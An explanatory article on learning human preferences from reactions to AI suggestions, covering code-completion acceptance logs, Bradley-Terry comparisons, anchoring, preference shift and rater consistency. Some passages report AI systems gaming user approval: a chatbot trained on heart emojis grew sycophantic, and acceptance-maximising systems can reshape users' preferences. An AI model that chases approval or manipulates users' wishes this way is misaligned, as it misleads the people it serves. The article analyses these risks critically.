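# Learning human values from reactions to the AI's own suggestions

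## How accepted and rejected suggestions become a model of what someone wants

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they say and do. Much of its data comes from people's reactions to an AI system's own suggestions. A code editor shows a suggested next line in grey, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. A chatbot answers, and the user taps a heart or doesn't react. The company that runs the system logs each suggestion and the reaction to it, then fits a statistical model that predicts which suggestions people accept. The company uses those predictions as a measure of value, for instance to choose among candidate outputs or to provide the reward in further training.

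A suggestion is anything the system proposes or displays before the person answers, such as a draft, an action, a label or a predicted rating. The response is how the person reacts to it, by accepting, rejecting, ignoring, editing or rating it. The unaided preference is what the person would choose or say without seeing a suggestion. Engineers record responses but often want to know unaided preferences, and the two may differ because the suggestion can influence the response. It is also debatable whether people always have a settled preference to find.

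After each meeting, an AI office assistant might write up the notes and propose either sharing them with the whole team or keeping them among the people who attended. The organiser accepts with one click or picks the other option. What do a few thousand of those clicks show about how people want their notes handled?

### Predicting acceptance

Code completion offers the best-documented data of this kind. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied GitHub Copilot, which proposes code when the programmer pauses. Its log records the time of each event, the code sent to the model, the suggestion and the programmer's action. Pressing a key such as tab counts as accepting a suggestion, and continuing to type counts as rejecting it, so programmers never have to reject one explicitly. Over two weeks, 535 Python programmers at Microsoft were shown 168,807 suggestions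 and accepted 33,523, about one in five.

The logistic acceptance model turns such a log into predictions. It gives each suggestion s in situation x a score v(x, s) and converts the score into a probability:

P(accept | x, s) = σ(v(x, s)), where σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of acceptance, 0.62 means 65%, and −1.39 means 20%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the probabilities match the logged responses as closely as possible. Mozannar and colleagues' best predictor, an ensemble of decision trees, ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 81%, but a model that always predicted rejection would be right about 80% of the time.

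Nothing so far concerns value. To get there, the engineer has to assume something about the person, namely that accepting a suggestion means preferring it to no suggestion. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put that reading in a general form. They treat a human reaction as a choice from a set of options C, in which the probability of choosing option c rises exponentially with its reward r(c):

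P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random at β = 0 and almost always the best option at very high β. If the only options are the suggestion and going without it, the formula becomes the logistic acceptance model, with v = β·(r(suggestion) − r(nothing)). The model therefore assumes that the person compared exactly those two options, and that mistakes depend only on the difference in their value. A programmer who keeps typing without reading the grey text has made no such comparison. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options isn't observed, the analyst may misidentify it and infer the wrong reward.

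That programmer is not a rare case. In an earlier study by the same team, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing when each one appeared. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptance from 62% to 84%. Labelling after the fact may have inflated the gain, but it is a large one. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. The most important predictors in its model were the version of the editor and the share of past suggestions the developer had accepted. The editor version partly reflects the version of the underlying AI model, but the acceptance history describes the developer, and a developer who accepts out of habit makes the suggestions look good.

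### Using acceptance as a reward

Companies nonetheless train on these signals directly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the code editor Cursor does it, using a simplified example. Suppose the engineers want a suggestion to appear only if its chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25%. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. The expected reward of showing a suggestion is then 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwelcome interruptions. *Improving Composer through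 real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours.

Choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance can favour the wrong ones even when the predictions are accurate. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to rank the fragments. Ideally, the full solution would rank first. Once the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was only the first token (a word or piece of a word). Short fragments give a programmer less to disagree with, but the model also learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, so some of the bias may reflect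 what Copilot tended to show. GitHub had the same problem with the original Copilot, which aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub concedes in *The road to better completions* that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji from the user. Only about one answer in a thousand got a heart, and the rest counted as negative examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. The team then trained the chatbot to score well. In the most aggressive version, hearts rose by 28% and the tone became bubblier, but measured helpfulness and safety slipped. Too much of this training produced repetitive endings such as "Bye!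 Sending Love!" Although the model predicted hearts very well, users' tendency to give them was only loosely related to whether an answer was any good.

### Comparing two options

Many systems ask which of two options is better instead of asking for a yes or no. The usual model for such answers dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option a score r and sets

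P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Only the difference counts. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing on its own.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. People watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and marked the better one. The fitted scores then served as the agent's reward. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback when it was applied to language models. There, a person compares two answers to the same prompt, typically both written by a model. An early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),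 used pairs from a single model. Neither option is a neutral baseline, and a person who would have written something quite different has no way to show it.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's preferences contain no cycles, that a single number captures how good an option is, that the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their numbers, and that answers are independent across pairs, whoever gives them. But people do have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators disagree with one another, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. Few practitioners take the assumptions literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation and recommends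 checking it against comparisons held back from training.

That check does not catch a bias that runs through all the data. Suppose each option has a pull d that owes nothing to its merits, such as a familiar format. In the simplest case, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the chance of A divided by the chance of B) are

[r(A) − r(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)]

The Bradley-Terry fit then returns r + d for each option and predicts new comparisons perfectly. If A is better by 0.3 but B has the stronger pull by 0.5, the log-odds of choosing A are −0.2, so only 45% choose A and the model ranks the worse option first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this argument in a more general setting, where people also vary in how much attention they pay. Uneven attention can be detectable, because exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over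 A sum to zero for every three options. Attention that varies from pair to pair generally violates this condition, but a consistent pull satisfies it, so this test can't detect one.

### Four ways a suggestion enters the data

Responses to suggestions reveal a person's unaided preferences as long as the suggestions don't change the person's wishes or judgment. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) simulated a typist who meets this condition. The typist decides on a sentence before starting to type and accepts a suggestion if and only if it matches what comes next. Real people differ from this ideal in four ways.

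Selection distorts the record because the system decides which options get judged. A music app that never plays jazz to a listener has no record of whether the listener would like it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, dealt with this problem when they trained a filter to hide completions that users would probably reject. An existing filter removes many such completions from the log, so they switched it off while collecting data. Users disliked the unfiltered tool enough that the team could gather only a fairly small training set. Selection also affects comparisons. If people are offered one muddled answer and one clear one, they will seem to care a great deal about clarity. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou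 (2025) analysed choices between pairs of chatbot answers and found that clarity helped to explain 48% of them. They attributed the prominence of clarity and accuracy partly to the many weak models in the pool.

The default effect is people's tendency to end up with the option that is preset or takes no effort. An office printer set to double-sided produces double-sided pages for people who would have been happy with either. GitHub's data policy also sets a default. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it may train its models on the code that individual Copilot users accept or modify unless they opt out, so a user who never opens the settings page is included.

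Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or option seen beforehand. A seller who thinks a used bicycle is worth €60 might ask for €70 after a website suggests €80. That price is halfway between the seller's own figure and the suggestion, so the anchor weight w is 0.5. Unlike the default effect, anchoring shifts the price even though the seller types it in.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that lasts after the suggestion is gone. For example, a navigation app proposes the riverside route every morning, and after a month the driver has grown fond of the river and takes that road even with the phone switched off. When the driver accepts the route now, that may reflect their current wishes quite accurately, but the system helped to create those wishes. A system trained to maximise acceptance can get more of its suggestions accepted by changing preferences in this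 way.

One job can involve all four. Some companies use an AI model to label online comments as abusive or harmless, and pay people to check the labels. The model's confidence may decide which comments reach a reviewer. Confirming a label may take one keystroke, while changing it takes three. A borderline comment can look worse when it is already labelled abusive. After some weeks, the reviewer's own idea of abuse may have moved closer to the model's. The company stores the results as human judgments and trains the next model on them.

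### What the meeting notes show

Now give the office assistant some invented figures. Suppose it handles a large number of similar meetings and decides at random what to propose.

| The assistant proposes | Notes shared with the team | Notes kept among attendees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sharing | 65% | 35% |
| keeping them private | 40% | 60% |
| nothing | 56% | 44% |

One company ships a version that always proposes sharing. Users accept 65% of the time, and its engineers conclude that 65% of people want their notes shared. A second company ships a version that always proposes privacy, to the same people for the same meetings. Users accept 60% of the time, and its engineers conclude that 60% want privacy and 40% want sharing. With no suggestion, 56% share, so the first company's estimate for sharing is 9 percentage points too high. The second company's is 16 points too low, and its engineers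 wrongly conclude that most people want privacy.

Neither company can find the mistake in its own records. The first company's model predicts that 65% of organisers will accept, and the next month 65% do. Collecting more data of the same kind only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. The 25-point difference between the two versions shows that the suggestion affects organisers' choices, but not why. Perhaps organisers take whatever needs one click, or perhaps they read the proposal as a hint about what is normal in the office. Some may have changed their minds for good.

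## Deciding which preference the answers should reveal

Of the organisers who saw no proposal, 56% shared their notes. The engineers should treat that as the true figure, and the other two as distortions, only if they want to know what organisers prefer without a suggestion. Suppose a later version of the assistant proposes sharing because two people on the invitation list missed the meeting. An organiser who had forgotten about them, and now shares the notes, has probably made a better decision than they would have alone. If the engineers correct for that change, they remove the useful part of the suggestion.

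### Three possible targets

Besides the unaided preference, an engineer might want to estimate two others. One is the preference after seeing the suggestion, which reflects what the person learned from it and any other influence it had on them. The other is the preference after informed reflection, what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to weigh them.

A person's unaided preference, their preference after seeing the suggestion, and their preference on reflection are often the same, but they can differ in ordinary situations. Suppose a travel app proposes the train and mentions that the airport will be closed on Sunday. A traveller who would have booked a flight takes the train, and would also choose it on reflection, so only the unaided preference differs. Suppose instead that a grocery app lists oat milk first without giving a reason. A hurried shopper taps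 it, but would have bought cow's milk unaided and would still prefer it on reflection, so only the preference after seeing the suggestion differs. All three preferences differ when a phone company proposes its unlimited plan to a customer who would have picked the cheapest one, and the customer agrees, but would have chosen the plan in between after looking at last year's bills.

The preference a person has after seeing the suggestion is the easiest to observe, and it predicts what will happen when the system runs. But a company can strengthen that preference by promoting its suggestions more aggressively. The unaided preference avoids this problem, at least until suggestions have permanently changed what people want, but it may rest on ignorance. Acting on the preference a person would have after informed reflection comes closest to what most people mean by acting in someone's interest.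 However, nobody can observe that preference directly, and whoever chooses the facts can lead the person to a conclusion.

### Information and mere influence

A suggestion should change a person's answer when it tells them something new, but not merely because it came first. An engineer can separate these effects by giving people the same fact without the proposal. Suppose that, for meetings someone missed, 56% of organisers share when the assistant says nothing, 61% when it mentions the absence, and 65% when it also proposes sharing. Then 5 percentage points of the rise come from the information and 4 from the proposal.

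Even those 4 points may not be pure influence, because organisers may take the proposal as a hint about what is normal. They can't tell whether the assistant learned it from colleagues' choices or, as in the original trial, picked it at random. Some people find even arbitrary numbers informative. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) cites two earlier experiments that used digits from participants' social security numbers as arbitrary prices. In one, 34% of participants considered the number informative, and in the other 15% did.

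In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) separated information from influence by changing the order in which students saw suggested sums. They had 44 students listen to three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. After each one, they asked whether the student would hypothetically hear it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the lowest payment the student would really accept. The hypothetical sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for half the students, and 90, 50 and then 10 for the other half. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three sums, so students who used them as evidence of a fair price should have asked for about the same payment. But those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, so the first sum still affected their answers more than the latest one.

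### Preferences made on the spot

All three targets presuppose that the person has a preference to find. Psychologists have doubted this for decades. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people reverse their preferences when the experimenter asks in a different way. In one, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one:

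- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Among the people who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% did the same.

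The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little, while people who choose focus more on the odds. Economists tried to discredit the finding with better incentives and tighter controls, but mostly reproduced it. The reversals disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

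The effect also occurs outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one with a lower cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A company that records choices and a company that asks for numbers could therefore rank the same two options in opposite orders, even if both keep accurate records.

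Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Such a preference still reflects real considerations, whereas a person with a non-attitude has no view on the matter and answers because someone asked. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which compared Americans' answers to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, the answers correlated so weakly from one interview to the next that many people seemed to be answering more or less at random. Vague questions and real changes of mind also weaken the correlation, and political scientists still argue about how many citizens have non-attitudes.

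### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Answers that look sensible can still depend on an arbitrary number. This is more troubling than random answers for anyone who learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, because random answers at least look random. In their best-known experiment, Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest.

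Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the level of the answers is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense. The same pattern appeared when 132 students said how much they would have to be paid to listen to a shrill tone. They demanded about 60 cents on average if their first question mentioned 50 cents, and about 40 if it mentioned 10. Both groups asked for more money to hear a longer tone, and the gap between them remained after nine rounds. An analyst with data from only one group would see consistent answers and think these people had a clear price for their discomfort.

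Later experiments have mostly found a smaller effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that another team's results, reported as a failure to replicate the original, agreed with it entirely.

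Yoon and colleagues made the fullest comparison, combining their own experiments with three earlier ones. Across 30 product measurements, the arbitrary number and the stated price had an average correlation of 0.27, while the original correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Raising the arbitrary number by a dollar raised the stated price by about 23 cents. If the pull is proportional to the distance, the anchor weight w is 0.23. Only the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues showed no effect, perhaps partly because its arbitrary prices more often fell outside the range people would consider. If nobody would pay even $25 for the chocolates, suggesting $75 has little more effect than suggesting $25. The effect on prices is probably real, but an engineer who assumed it was as large as in the original results would often overcorrect.

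### How consistent are the people who rate AI answers?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend treating each differently. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

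| Kind of response | Example from one person | Cases | Recommended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask better, interpret with caution |
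| Measurement artefact: a misread task or scale | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, possibly still unsettled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The team picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a view on the exchange.

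Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to find such responses. An engineer can ask the same question again later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare a person's answers to different questions about the same value. The team tried the rewording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are. For three pairs of requests that seemed to differ only in wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the whole analysis covered only seven pairs, so the percentages could be quite different on other material.

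The team split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Dropping the less consistent half changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts, and those verdicts are the labels a company would train on.

That is a large change, but it may not be an improvement. The score measures how widely a person's ratings vary within one subject, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones will therefore look less reliable than someone who condemns the whole subject. The simulated verdicts also came from only five raters at a time, and the team did not compare them with the result of dropping a random half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to a better reward model.

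Consistent answers also don't prove that the answers reveal the intended preference. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test while rating the wrong quality. An organiser who accepts whatever the assistant proposes will look perfectly stable as long as the assistant keeps proposing the same thing, so tests of reactions to suggestions have to vary the suggestion.

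### Choices that people don't recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better answer in each pair. After some choices, they saw the selected answer on a new page and were asked why they had picked it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

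One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Only 21% of the written reasons drew on the swapped text in this way, while 34.5% fitted the answer the person had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Many participants apparently kept some memory of their choice and either missed the swap or didn't bother to report it.

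The experiment is therefore better evidence about memory and attention than about preferences. The page gave no label and no second answer to compare, and most participants had no stake in the subjects of the texts. The swap also happened after the choice, so an ordinary annotation system would already have stored the right label. Wu did not ask people to choose again, which would have directly tested whether their preferences were stable. But the result does undermine the common safeguard of asking people to explain their choice and taking a fluent explanation as proof that they meant it.

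In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The signal, measured as the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell to half its size with 16% of labels flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and with 33% flipped for one with 2 billion. Accuracy on test pairs with unflipped labels hardly changed, and the smaller model lost only 2.5 percentage points when 20% of the training labels were flipped.

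Wu presents this as damage that the usual metric hides. The arithmetic of random flips makes it look less sinister. If people prefer answer A with probability p, and a fraction s of the labels flips at random, the data show A winning with probability

s + (1 − 2s)·p

With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, that probability is 0.74. The log-odds, which a Bradley-Terry model uses as the difference in scores, fall from 2.20 to 1.05. The signal halves, but A still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, so we should expect high accuracy. The weaker signal still does some harm. When Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the picks got worse as the flips increased.

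Flips that concentrate on particular pairs are more dangerous. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal almost vanished, while flipping the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. A suggestion is also most likely to change the answer when the pair is close. But the experiments used two small models and one dataset, and they don't show how many real labels are wrong. The 91% is the share of swaps that people let pass, so it can't be compared with the 16% or the 33%.

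### What can still be estimated

These results don't show that people lack preferences. Most of the reworded requests in PluriHarms got similar ratings, and for one harmless pair about executives' education, 89% of the ratings were similar. The business students disagreed widely about what a keyboard was worth to them, but nearly all ranked it above the trackball. When Ariely and colleagues asked other students to rank an unpleasant sound among annoyances such as missing a bus, the arbitrary price had no detectable effect on the ranking. An engineer who needs only a ranking can sometimes get a reliable one even when people's absolute numbers are useless.

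Developers can also record that a preference varies with context. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking A over B in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference that a company can reasonably train on. That figure could mean that the person wavers in every setting, or that they always choose A in three settings and always B in the fourth. Repeating the question within each setting distinguishes these cases. If the fourth setting is a meeting about someone's health, the model should learn the variation. If it is the one where B has the larger button, the variation is an effect of the design, and a model that learns it is learning how button size affects choices.

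If people form their preferences on the spot, what they would prefer after informed reflection depends partly on how someone designs the process of reflection. Slovic quotes an earlier paper in which he and two colleagues compare designers of surveys about people's values to architects building a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor who frames a patient's options for informed consent helps create the patient's preference, and should do so knowingly and without taking over. The comparison doesn't settle which facts to present, but it implies that the people who choose them are responsible for that choice.

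### Choosing before collecting data

The engineer should first write down the purpose of the estimate, the facts people should have when they answer, and the features of the suggestion that should make no difference, such as its position or the number of clicks.

If the only purpose is to forecast whether people will accept a suggestion, the target is their preference after seeing it, and the forecast holds only for that version of the suggestion. If the estimate will decide what the system proposes or rewards, the target should be the answer people would give if they had the listed facts but had not seen the proposal. For familiar, low-stakes matters such as music, people already have the facts, so this is their unaided preference. When a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, it is worth the extra effort to give a smaller group the main arguments on each side and time to think before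 they answer.

A small pilot can then show whether the chosen preference exists. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Some of the repeats should change features that ought to make no difference. If the answers change with those features, the engineer should report the range or find a better way to ask. If the answers are inconsistent even when nothing has changed, there may be no preference to estimate, and the system's behaviour needs some other justification, such as cost or safety.

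The company wants to decide what its assistant should propose doing with the meeting notes. Its engineers would tell a sample of organisers which people missed the meeting and whether the notes contain anything confidential, without proposing anything. If about 60% choose to share the notes regardless of which button comes first, the engineers have a figure they can use. If the percentage swings between 40% and 65% with the order of the buttons, they have no good reason to pick a number in between, and the assistant should ask each organiser without making a proposal.

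## Measuring how far a suggestion moves the answer

The assistant once chose its proposals at random, which is the only reason the company knows that they shift organisers' answers. Few live systems do this, so engineers usually have to set up the experiment themselves. The experiment requires three groups of people and a follow-up question some time later.

### Three groups and a later question

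A computer randomly assigns each organiser to one of three groups. One group sees no suggestion, another sees the assistant's actual suggestion, and the third sees a suggestion that the engineers have altered. For a choice between two options, the altered suggestion is the other option. For a predicted film rating, it might be a star too high or too low. Everything else on the screen stays the same, including the facts about the meeting. A few weeks later, the assistant asks everyone about a new meeting of the same kind without suggesting an answer.

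Because the groups were assigned at random, they would have given much the same answers if nobody had seen a suggestion. Suppose the company's real assistant always proposes sharing. On the first question, the groups answer as they did in the original trial. On the later question, 59% of the group that saw the real suggestion choose to share.

| Comparison | Share of organisers who share | What the difference measures |
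| --- | --- | --- |
| Real suggestion and none, first question | 65% and 56% | The total effect of the live suggestion on the response: 9 points |
| Real suggestion and altered one, first question | 65% and 40% | How much the response depends on which option the assistant proposes: 25 points |
| Real suggestion and none, later question | 59% and 56% | The preference shift: 3 points |

Of the original 9 points, 3 have lasted. The other 6 were a change in organisers' answers without a lasting change in what they want. Some of the lasting change may be worthwhile, for example if organisers discovered that colleagues like to read the notes. Some may also be habit, since someone who has clicked "share" all month may click it again without thinking.

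The altered suggestion is useful even though the company never intends to ship it. Without it, engineers can miss a strong influence whenever the system is right on average. Suppose an app predicts four stars for a song that listeners would rate at four on average. Listeners who would have given it three stars now give a little more, and those who would have given five give a little less. The average stays at four however strong the influence is, so comparing it with the no-suggestion group's average doesn't reveal the effect.

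It usually makes sense to randomise by person. If the assistant randomised before every meeting instead, Monday's proposal could influence Tuesday's answer, and the no-suggestion answers would no longer be unaided. Randomising within each person does let engineers compare people with themselves. *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, randomised recommendations film by film for each person. It also asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen, to separate the effect of noticing a film from the effect of learning about it. Randomising within each person works better for films, which people judge one at a time, than for a general policy on meeting notes.

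Engineers should also compare the full groups as they were randomly assigned, without regrouping people by whether they accepted the suggestion. People who accept a suggestion mostly agreed with it already, so comparing them with people who ignored it would exaggerate the suggestion's effect.

### How many people it takes

To tell two percentages p₁ and p₂ apart, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

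The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For 56% and 65%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2464 + 0.2275) / 0.0081, or about 460 organisers per group and 1,380 in all.

The number of organisers needed depends mostly on the size of the difference. About 60 per group are enough to tell 65% from 40%, but telling 59% from 56% at the later question takes more than 4,200. With only 460 per group, the later comparison has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence against a shift of 3 points. A company that can't recruit thousands of people can compare the two opposite suggestions instead. If 51% of the group that saw the privacy proposal share later on, telling 51% from 59% takes about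 600 per group. This comparison shows whether suggestions have a lasting effect, but not how much of that effect comes from the suggestion the company actually uses.

Ten answers from each of 46 organisers give less information than one answer from each of 460, because one person's answers resemble each other. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so a group needs about 1,700 answers from 170 organisers instead of 460 from 46.

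### Displayed ratings

In an early test of this kind, *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated. Users mostly repeated their earlier rating when the site showed no prediction, but tended to move towards a false prediction set one point above or below it. Some switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*. People rating films for the first time also leaned towards the prediction shown, whether it was accurate or skewed. Users were less satisfied with the site when its predictions were wrong, so a company that tests altered suggestions on its customers should keep the test small.

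These people had seen the films before the experiment and rated them from memory, so the prediction may have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, avoided this problem by asking for ratings immediately after people had watched or read something. They had described the same three laboratory experiments two years earlier at the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011). The table shows the gap between ratings when the displayed predictions were three stars apart. Dividing that gap by three gives the pull per star, an estimate of the anchor weight w.

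| What people rated, out of 5 stars | Participants | Displayed prediction | Gap in ratings | Pull per star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One episode of a comedy | 206 | 1.5 or 4.5, regardless of the person's taste | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| A television show new to the person | 197 | A real prediction, raised or lowered by 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | 61 | A real prediction, raised or lowered by up to 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

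In the experiment with real predictions for television shows, one group saw the system's predictions unaltered and another saw none. On average, the two groups rated shows 0.13 and 0.14 stars above the system's predictions, respectively. Altered predictions did pull ratings toward them, so an engineer who compared only these two groups would have wrongly concluded that predictions don't affect ratings.

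In the joke experiment, ratings moved roughly in proportion to how far the displayed prediction had been altered. Each participant saw predictions altered by half a star, one star or one and a half stars, and ratings moved by an average of about 0.35 stars for every star of alteration. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some participants followed the prediction closely and others apparently ignored it. Engineers can use such measurements to correct logged ratings, but a single correction for everyone will fit many people badly.

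In the comedy experiment, seeing the prediction before rather than after the episode made no detectable difference, so the prediction seems to have influenced people's ratings more than their enjoyment. Some participants learned that the system was in an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. For them, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the prediction's influence depends on how reliable the system seems. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, and the 0.45-star reduction has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could be due to chance.

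### Suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when people check labels suggested by a language model. The experiment had 350 crowd workers and preregistered hypotheses. In the main part, workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about health and vaccination. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's choices as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people in each group labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

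Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on the format. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's picks rose from 8% to 38% when the themes were already highlighted. Some of that increase may be due to the effort of correcting a pre-filled label, which Beck studies in separate work. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the community. Unaided workers identified data as a motive for people's vaccination decisions in 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive, while workers who saw GPT-4's list identified it in 19.

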